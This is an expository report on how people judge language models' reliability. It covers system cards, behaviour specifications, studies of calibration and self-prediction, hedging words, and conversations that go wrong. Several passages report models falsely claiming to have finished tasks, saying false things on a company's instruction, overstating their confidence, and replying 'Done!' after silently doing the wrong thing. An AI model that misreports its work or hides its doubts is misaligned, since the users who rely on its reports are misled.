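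Telling a language model to answer as someone from another culture may not make it reproduce cultural differences. Schröder and colleagues cite a study by Kwok and colleagues in which models given such instructions failed to do so.

People can also do many things they can't put into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say what has changed, and her written account of the shift will begin with the readings that confirmed the decline. Psych-101 can't fill this gap, because its makers left out experiments that would have lost too much when written as text. A language model that advises a trainee nurse may therefore have a record of the textbook signs but not of what her senior colleague looks at first.

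An average may not describe any individual. In the moral scenarios, people rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35 on average, but the standard deviation was 2.93 on a scale eight points wide, so many people approved and many strongly disapproved. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07. The researchers hadn't asked it to play ten different people, so this doesn't test whether it could. Centaur's varied strategies in the two-step task suggest that training on individual sessions can preserve some of the differences between people.

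For the 2025 dataset Twin-2K-500, Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked about 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each, on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic choices. Other researchers can use it to study individual differences by giving a language model some of one person's answers and testing whether it predicts the rest. In a follow-up across 19 studies, the answers of such "digital twins" had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated. Park and colleagues obtained much more encouraging results from interviews, although the two studies used different questions and measures. Because all the participants were American, the dataset adds detail about individuals but doesn't widen the range of societies covered.

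A more basic difference is that most of the experiments in Psych-101 are more structured than a conversation. A participant who chooses between two rockets has a fixed set of options and a clear goal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may not know what to ask, may leave out the medicine they started last week, and may misread the answer. The main categories in Psych-101 are gambling tasks, decision-making, memory, learning from examples and multi-step choices. Tasks in these categories don't measure what people believe about an AI system or how a reply changes that belief.

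Collections of real chatbot conversations contain what people typed, but usually not what they already knew, what they expected the system to know or whether they acted on the answer. In December 2025, Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude asked people how they use AI at work. The transcripts record people's opinions of AI systems in their own words, but only what people remembered and were willing to tell. Interviews conducted by a language model may also attract people who are already comfortable talking to one.

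## What models and their makers tell people about the models' limits

Someone deciding how far to trust a chatbot can read what its developer has published about it or ask the chatbot how sure it is of an answer. The published documents are long and mostly cover other topics. The chatbot's stated confidence applies to the specific answer, but it is useful only if it is lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong and if people interpret the wording correctly.

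### What a system card contains

A *system card* is a developer's account of how it tested a model before release and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two models are the same network with different safeguards, and Fable is for general use. Anthropic tested the network in seven areas: catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking, harmful requests, safety when the model acts on a computer, alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), its possible welfare, and general capabilities.

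A few findings bear on whether to trust the model's answers. When it handles factual questions without looking anything up, it declines to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It is less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is more likely than other recent Claude models to say something false when a company instructs it to and the harm seems low. The part on honesty and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) is about five pages long.

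Findings like these are averages over many test questions. If a model answers 85 out of 100 factual questions correctly, a tenant who asks it how much notice her landlord must give still doesn't know whether the answer she gets is wrong. Her question may also be harder for the model than those in the test, or easier because the product can search the web.

A system card can include error rates from deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built one set of safety tests around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also ran these tests without the separate safeguards that surround the model in the product. The results are useful for comparing one model with the next, but anyone who read them as the product's normal error rate would think the product worse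 than it is.

The figures can also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the first evaluation incorrectly. The change log records the correction, but someone who read the card in the first week would have to check it again to see the change.

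No published study seems to have measured who reads system cards, but their length makes it unlikely that many ordinary users do. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages, according to the review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, which summarizes Anthropic's own summary and adds some points. People who learn anything from a card probably learn it from a review like this one or from a news story.

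### Behaviour specifications and the law

A behaviour specification describes how a model should behave, and a system card reports how it behaved in tests. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it publishes its specification partly so that more people can understand AI and help shape it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules in an earlier edition, including that a model should not lie or be sycophantic, should ask clarifying questions when appropriate and should express uncertainty.

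OpenAI classed the rule about uncertainty as a guideline, the easiest kind of rule to override. In a later edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises that customising its models will never override any principle above that level, which leaves the guidelines open to change. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require them to. An insurance company could therefore instruct its chatbot to sound certain, and a customer who had read the specification would expect the chatbot to mention doubts that the company had told it to leave out.

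The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. They must also document what the models can and can't do, but this documentation is for regulators and companies that build products on the models. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, it will require instructions on accuracy and known limitations, which go to the organisation using the system rather than to the applicant. A company that offers an ordinary chatbot can meet its duties to users under the Act without telling them how often the chatbot's answers are wrong.

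### Calibration and discrimination

If the documents don't show whether a particular answer is right, the model's own confidence might. Confidence can be informative in two ways. It has good *calibration* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70 per cent of answers given with 70 per cent confidence are correct. It has good *discrimination* if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever its average level.

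Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions and get the same 70 right. The first gives its confidence as 70 per cent for every answer. The second gives 95 per cent for its right answers and 85 per cent for its wrong ones.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 70 right answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 92% |
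| Calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |

The first assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The second is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could reject exactly the 30 wrong answers.

To calculate the calibration error in the table, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers:

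calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) · |average confidence − share right|

For the second assistant, this is 0.7 · |0.95 − 1| + 0.3 · |0.85 − 0| = 0.29. They measure discrimination by how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Whether language models can predict their own success

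An assistant about to spend an hour on a task should ideally warn the person if it is likely to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can do this. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then separately had them attempt the tasks.

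Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't, but more capable models were not generally better at this. Among the Claude models, though, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at making the distinction. Most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers had to switch off the models' extended reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

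In a second experiment, they offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, each of which it could accept or decline. For each contract it accepted, the model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, so accepting a contract with probability of success p had an expected profit of 2p − 1 dollars.

The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. But a model that estimated its chance of success at 80 per cent would predict an average profit of 60 cents and accept the contract.

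The models could see the results of their earlier contracts, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and was accepting only about half by the fifth contract. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits most. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets, although it was larger.

The improvement came mostly from caution. Sonnet 3.5 became no better at telling which tasks it could do, but a model can use whatever ability it has to do this only if it declines some contracts. After failing about half the time, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Their decisions about which contracts to accept were roughly rational given those predictions, so Barkan and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' estimates of their own ability.

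The third experiment used about 500 longer tasks that required repairing real software. After every step, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to succeed in the end. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, and then rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Their estimates therefore became better at distinguishing the two groups at first, but in the later steps they were worse at it than at the start.

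Most of the OpenAI models got better at discriminating as they worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before each step were no better than the others. Someone who asks a coding assistant how a job is going halfway through may therefore get a more optimistic answer than at the start, even if the job is going badly. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on the work they had submitted, so the timing and wording of the question matter.

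The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger ones have appeared since. The overconfidence persisted into early 2026. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, judging work it had already finished, estimated its success rate at 77 per cent when the actual rate was 22 per cent. Anthropic's latest model makes fewer false claims to have completed a task, which suggests some progress, but a model can avoid such claims and still be too optimistic before it starts.

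In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes a study in which Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues compared people with four chatbots on tasks such as trivia and identifying drawings. Both the people and the chatbots overestimated how well they would do. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots tended to raise theirs. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

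Those chatbots are now old, and the comparison isn't entirely in people's favour. Barkan and colleagues note that in the same study, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better. People and models differed in how they responded to having done the task. A person who has just done twenty drawings badly will usually be less sure of the twenty-first, and expecting the same of a chatbot is a form of human projection.

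### What people learn from a model's explanation

A model may estimate its own accuracy well but not convey that estimate to people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence read out of a network with the confidence people felt after reading its answers. The study tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini on short-answer trivia questions.

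For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D. For the trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". The participants never saw these numbers, which chatbots don't normally display. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

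In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the model's usual style. In the second, 179 people read explanations, in one of three lengths, in which the model described itself as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Every participant judged 40 questions.

With the usual explanations, people's confidence was less accurate than the models' on both measures. The models' own probabilities had discrimination scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people scored about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. The calibration gap was largest for the multiple-choice questions, where people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not significantly better at judging the answers.

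The researchers' choice of questions may have made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so that the experiment covered every confidence level. GPT-4o answered 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment, and participants could not have known this. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

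Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, which is no evidence of a real effect. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people partly used length as a sign of accuracy.

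One group of researchers suggested two possible causes of overconfident explanations but tested neither. People who rate answers during a model's training may prefer detailed ones, which would teach the model to write more convincingly than its knowledge justifies. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

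In the second experiment, people were least confident in an answer when the model's wording was "not sure" and most confident when it was "sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, so "sure" could accompany an answer to which the model gave a low probability.

They then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, for example, they counted "not sure" as a match when the probability was 65 per cent or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65 and 75 per cent, and "sure" above that. They kept only people's judgements of matching explanations and recalculated both calibration error (lower is better) and discrimination (higher is better).

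| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: the model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: the model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

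Both gaps narrowed for all three models, and a smaller experiment with differently worded explanations gave similar results. This is good evidence that people can learn a fair amount about a model's confidence from a few words. It is weaker evidence of how much such wording would help in a real product, because nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

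The researchers also chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data they used to measure the result, which makes the result look better than it should. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, people's discrimination was 0.649 and their calibration error was 0.203. Both figures are still better than with the usual explanations. Most of the improvement in calibration, and more than half of the improvement in discrimination, did not depend on choosing the best cut-offs.

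The matched wording didn't help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants, few of whom knew the subjects, accepted the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who can't check it. Outside an experiment, the tenant could look up the notice period or call an advice line, but the study didn't measure whether better wording leads people to do that.

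Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. One question described two carts that collide and stick together, and asked what they have in common right afterwards. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to sound sure, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is also false. The unsure explanation would give a careful reader a bad reason to doubt a correct answer. A separate sentence or a number could convey the confidence without asking the model to invent an argument for it.

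### What "unlikely" means to people and to models

When a model writes "side effects are unlikely", the reader has to turn "unlikely" into a rough probability. Psychologists study this by asking people what percentage they associate with different expressions. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 such studies. People broadly agree on the order of the words but give them different numbers, which also depend on the context. "Possible" is especially ambiguous, because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others near 50 per cent.

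In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) compared Mosteller and Youtz's figures with those of 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked it ten times what percentage each one conveyed. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 for people.

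The models gave most of the other words somewhat higher probabilities than people do. The probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85 per cent for people and about 96 for the models, so the models' figures were about five points higher per word on average. Petridis and colleagues also found signs that the difference is about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but they could not clearly distinguish this from chance.

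If a model uses "unlikely" for a 20 per cent risk of a side effect and the patient takes it to mean 15 per cent, the patient will be slightly too reassured. If the model had written that recovery was unlikely, the same difference would make the patient slightly too pessimistic. Five percentage points may matter for a serious side effect, but readers disagree with each other by much more than that about words like "possible". Putting a number next to the word would reduce both problems, provided the model has a sensible one.

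To test whether the models used the words consistently, the researchers gave them a percentage, asked for a word that described it, and then separately asked what percentage that word meant. The two percentages differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Four models, all small, were off by more than 25 points, the error they would have had by always answering "50". How informative a hedge is therefore depends on the model.

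All of these tests used words on their own. According to earlier work by Catarina Belem and colleagues, which Petridis and colleagues cite, a model interprets the same word as a higher probability when it is attached to a statement the model treats as true, and this effect is much stronger than in people. A model may also write "unlikely" because medical leaflets often do, without estimating any risk. The number a model gives when asked to translate a word may therefore differ from any estimate it made when it used that word in an answer.

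### Uncertainty that a model cannot detect

If a model bases its wording only on its internal confidence, the wording can't separate right answers from wrong ones better than that confidence does. GPT-3.5's discrimination score is about 0.75, which means that in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher confidence about a quarter of the time. Wording that matched the model's confidence would then make the wrong answer sound more certain, and a reader could correct for this only with knowledge from another source.

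In some fields, a model's confidence is almost unrelated to its accuracy. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and the experts about 20 per cent. Both also rated how well each result could be predicted without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for the results they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent for those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20 per cent however predictable they rated a result and however confident they said they were.

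The experts were right only about a fifth of the time overall, so at most about a quarter of their predictions can have been in the group with 80 per cent accuracy. A laboratory could still act on those and test the rest, which it couldn't do with the models' predictions. A developer could make the models well calibrated on these questions by training them to report 20 per cent confidence every time. But like the first assistant in the earlier example, they still wouldn't help the laboratory choose which predictions to trust.

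When a model's confidence is informative, it may mostly reflect how hard the task is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined this with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which did household tasks in a text-based simulation. Their confidence in the first few steps scored about 0.83 at separating tasks they usually completed from tasks they usually failed. It scored only 0.61 for one model and 0.46 for the other at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task.

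Over whole attempts, both models scored about 0.65 on that second comparison. A rule based only on the number of steps the model had taken scored higher, at 0.75 and 0.68, because failed attempts tended to last longer. The early scores come from only about 20 tasks at which a model both succeeded and failed, and larger models may do better. But the distinction matters to someone waiting for a result, because a warning that spreadsheets like hers are difficult is useful before she hands one over, while afterwards she needs to know whether the model has made a mistake in this one.

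A model's predictions about itself may also describe AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour in tests of capability, sycophancy and other tendencies. The leading models described themselves no more accurately than smaller models did. When the models could see the test questions, their scores for predicting their own behaviour were also similar, at 0.36 for the leading models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The leading models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. A chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes may therefore be true of chatbots in general without reflecting any specific information about its own weaknesses.

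Cash still recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is when the answer is important, and treating low confidence as a reason not to trust the answer. High confidence deserves less weight, since most of these experiments found models overconfident. A model's confidence also reflects only what it has taken into account. A chatbot may be right to be confident that an ordinary dose of a painkiller is safe for most adults, and still give a dangerous answer to someone with kidney disease if she doesn't mention it and the chatbot doesn't ask.

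## How misunderstandings are repaired or missed in conversation

If the chatbot asked the woman with kidney disease about her medical history before recommending a painkiller, she would probably mention the disease, and the chatbot could change its advice. She could also mention it unprompted, but only if she already knew that kidney disease affects which painkillers are safe.

### How people establish common ground

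*Grounding in Communication*, a 1991 chapter by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, explains how people deal with such gaps. One person presents something, such as a request or a piece of news. The other shows how they understood it, for example by nodding, answering or starting to do what the speaker wants. A listener who is unsure asks for clarification. If the response reveals a misunderstanding, either person can repair it by correcting or rephrasing what they said. The request or news becomes common ground once both people believe the listener has understood it well enough.

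How much evidence people need that they have understood each other depends on the purpose of the conversation. People often read back a phone number but rarely confirm a remark about the weather. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker may start with a short, incomplete request and let the listener ask for what is missing.

Suppose Maria has two meetings on Friday, one with her team and one with a supplier. She asks an assistant with access to her calendar to move Friday's meeting to Monday, meaning the one with the supplier. The assistant could ask which meeting she means, or it could move the team meeting and tell her. Maria would then see the mistake and correct the assistant, which would have to put the team meeting back and move the supplier meeting.

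Now suppose the assistant moves the team meeting and replies only "Done!" Maria takes this to mean that it understood her. But it would have written the same thing whichever meeting it had moved, so she can't tell from the reply that it moved the wrong one. She finds out only when the supplier arrives on Friday.

### How often language models ask for clarification

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had newer models answer 2,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Three of those models then labelled problems in the old and new answers, including their own. They judged that ChatGPT had gone ahead without seeking clarification in 39.5 per cent of cases, compared with 21.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By their labels, the share of answers that rested on an unstated assumption also fell, from 15.8 to 10.0 per cent.

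These labels are not very reliable. The labelling models agreed 63 per cent of the time on whether an answer had skipped a needed clarification, compared with about 53 per cent expected by chance, given how often they used the label. Newer models may well handle incomplete requests better, but the figures are a poor guide to how much better. The figures also cover only the first reply, and some misunderstandings become apparent only later.

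### When a task arrives in pieces

A person who starts with an incomplete request can supply the rest over the next few messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models put such pieces together in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into parts. One was a math problem about how long a boy named Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time.

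A model given Jay's speed of 20 snowballs an hour and his target of 60, but not told that snowballs melt, may answer three hours. When it is then told that he loses eight an hour, it has to give up that answer and redo the calculation. Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one new part of the instruction in each message. The tested model could reply in any way, and the conversation ended successfully as soon as it gave a correct answer. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each format.

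Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived complete, though the paper's introduction gives a smaller fall, from 90 to 65 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, wrote correct database queries 97.3 per cent of the time from complete instructions and 43.8 per cent of the time from split ones. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. To check whether the splitting had removed information, the researchers also listed all the pieces in a single message. Scores were about 95 per cent as high as with the original instruction, so most of the loss came from spreading the information across the conversation.

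A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task or that its results vary more. A model that averages 60 out of 100 might score about 60 every time, or it might score 100 in six attempts and 0 in the other four. Laban and colleagues therefore measured two other things for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th-percentile score

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

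When the task came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability more than doubled. On average, a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction were 50 points apart. So the models could often still do the task, but a small difference early in the conversation could determine whether they succeeded. Reducing the randomness of a model's word choices made single-message answers much more consistent, but had little effect on the longer conversations.

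The researchers traced the problem to several behaviors. The models often gave a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after new information had made it wrong. They also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation, and their long replies added more assumptions that were hard to separate from the user's request.

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when they received two more sentences with each message as when they received it all at once. A new sentence adds to a translation without changing much of what comes before it, whereas the melting snowballs change Jay's whole answer.

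Repeating the information helped, but only partly. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final summary of them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

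Even after a full summary, the models did worse than if they had never had the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put all their requirements in the first message. People can ask the model to collect these requirements. This advice helps only people who have noticed that something is wrong.

The simulated user is a limitation of the experiment. Laban and colleagues think it made the test easier than real life, because it always supplied everything the model needed and never gave up or changed the subject. But it also didn't check the model's answers. A real person who read "three hours" might have objected that the snowballs were melting, or asked how the model got that figure. The loss in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiment. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini,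 the loss appeared even when the task was split into only two parts.

### Re-tests with models from 2026

The models in that experiment are now old, but two papers from September 2026 repeated it with newer ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 of the same tasks in four subjects. Their eight models averaged 91.7 per cent with the whole task in one message and 55.4 per cent with the task in pieces. Three of the newer models scored as follows (in per cent, for one message and then for several):

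| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96 / 93 | 97 / 88 | 98 / 95 |
| Arithmetic | 95 / 77 | 95 / 65 | 98 / 56 |
| Using software tools | 87 / 41 | 95 / 51 | 94 / 38 |
| Database queries | 94 / 43 | 94 / 42 | 93 / 36 |

The programming results are a real improvement, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may explain them. The database results are harder to interpret because five of the eight models scored 42 or 43 per cent, despite differing greatly in size and ability. The similar scores may be partly due to the tasks or to how the test reveals them.

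*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on all six of the original kinds of task. Every model scored lower when instructions came in pieces than when they were complete, by between 13.7 and 22.4 points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least, although Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, so a model's score on complete instructions doesn't show how well it will handle a conversation.

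Both re-tests included Luna, so their results can be compared. Luna lost about 30 points in the first and 13.7 in the second. The second included two extra kinds of task, but even if Luna had lost nothing on those, its average loss on the other four would have been only about 21 points. The loss clearly still occurred in 2026, but its size depends a good deal on how researchers set up the test.

Letting models search for documents doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined questions that require facts from several sources. Searching improved the models' answers, but they still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. Performance dropped most with the search method that had worked best on complete questions.

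### Why a correction may not repair the mistake

When Maria corrects the assistant, the mistaken version of her request stays in the conversation. The model rereads it, along with her correction, each time it replies. Chen and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish what a person has mentioned from what they still want.

In one example, a shopper wants to know the cost of four bags, which is 300 dollars. In one version of the conversation, she asks about buying two bags instead but decides to stay with four, so the right answer is still 300 dollars. In another, she changes her order to two, and the right answer becomes 150 dollars. In a third, she asks about the quantity she has already given, without suggesting a change.

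All these additions lowered the models' accuracy, from 55.4 per cent without them to 51.0 after the questions, 49.9 after a change that the user accepted, and 47.4 after one that the user rejected. In conversations that went wrong only after a rejected change, about 60 per cent of the final answers contained the rejected detail. When the user accepted the change, about 31 per cent of the new errors contained the old detail.

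Some of this confusion occurs even without a long conversation. Accuracy was 84.2 per cent when a single message contained the task, a proposed change and its rejection, compared with 91.7 per cent for the task alone. Further discussion made the confusion worse. In a test of four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by about 21 points, compared with about 8 for four rounds of neutral questions.

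This complicates the idea that people should settle misunderstandings by talking them through. A question about something already agreed usually does little harm with another person and may reveal an error, but with these models it did slight harm. Questions might still be worth asking when they provide information the model needs, which the questions in this test did not. For example, if Maria's assistant asks which meeting she means, it gets information that it cannot do the task without.

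The model's own replies also remain in the conversation. To measure their influence, Li and colleagues replaced every model reply except the last in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, but this average combines large gains and losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51 per cent of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15 per cent of the successful ones now failed. The change helped on tasks that used software tools and hurt on programming tasks, where a model may need to build on code it has already written.

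Shorter conversations don't fully explain the improvement. In a sample of 264, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by about 7 points whether the replacements were short or long, so the content of the earlier replies must have mattered.

They then selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates how often a single reply caused the poor result, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and each gave the model another attempt that could succeed by luck. When they repeated 60 of the most effective replacements twice more, 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

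### Follow-up questions about health

Patients often ask a second question because the first answer was unclear or didn't fit their situation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested language models on such exchanges, using 238 conversations based on questions from real patients. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first questions and 59.0 on the next ones. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up, so a good first answer was a poor predictor of the quality of later ones.

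Follow-up questions may simply be harder. A patient might first ask what a drug is for, and then whether to stop taking it before an operation. Unlike the experiments with split instructions, the benchmark doesn't keep the difficulty constant, so it can't show how much of the fall comes from the conversation itself. It is still relevant to patients, who need good answers to the hard questions too. But it scores only the model's answers, so it doesn't measure whether patients misread or ignore good answers, or recognise bad ones.

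### Failures that nobody points out

People can repair a misunderstanding only if someone notices it. Potts and Sudhof tried to find out how often people don't point out a language model's failures. They used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between people and ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. After removing conversations that were explicit, adversarial or impossible to classify, they took a random sample of 100,000 in English.

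The researchers first read a sample of conversations themselves to work out the main kinds of failure, then used language models to label the rest in two steps. Three models marked specific events in each conversation, such as factual errors, user corrections or expressions of frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a short report of these marks and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

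Opus classed 63 per cent of the conversations as containing a failure. It classed 79 per cent of these failures as invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of a problem. It classed another 12 per cent as visible and 9 per cent as mixed, as when a user corrects one mistake but overlooks another. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would therefore miss most of the failures.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures into eight categories:

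| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| The confidence trap | The model presents false information as certain, and the person accepts it |
| The silent mismatch | The model does something other than what the person meant, but plausibly enough that nobody objects |
| The drift | The conversation loses touch with what the person wanted |
| The death spiral | The person keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same answer |
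| The contradiction unravel | The model contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| The walkaway | The person stops replying, although the problem remains unsolved |
| The partial recovery | The person or the model catches a mistake but doesn't fully put it right |
| The mystery failure | The person doesn't get what they wanted, and none of the other categories explains why |

Maria's meeting is a silent mismatch. Silent mismatches, walkaways and confidence traps were the three most common categories, and each occurred more often than all the visible failures combined. Only ten conversations were mystery failures. The word "invisible" describes some categories poorly. In a death spiral, for example, the person repeatedly corrects the model.

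The figure of 79 per cent includes conversations with only one message and one reply, which made up 63 per cent of the total. Any failure in these conversations counts as invisible, because someone who doesn't write a second message has no chance to object. In conversations with more than one message from the user, 50 per cent of the failures were invisible. That rate is still high, and it is the better estimate of how often people let a failure pass when they carry on talking.

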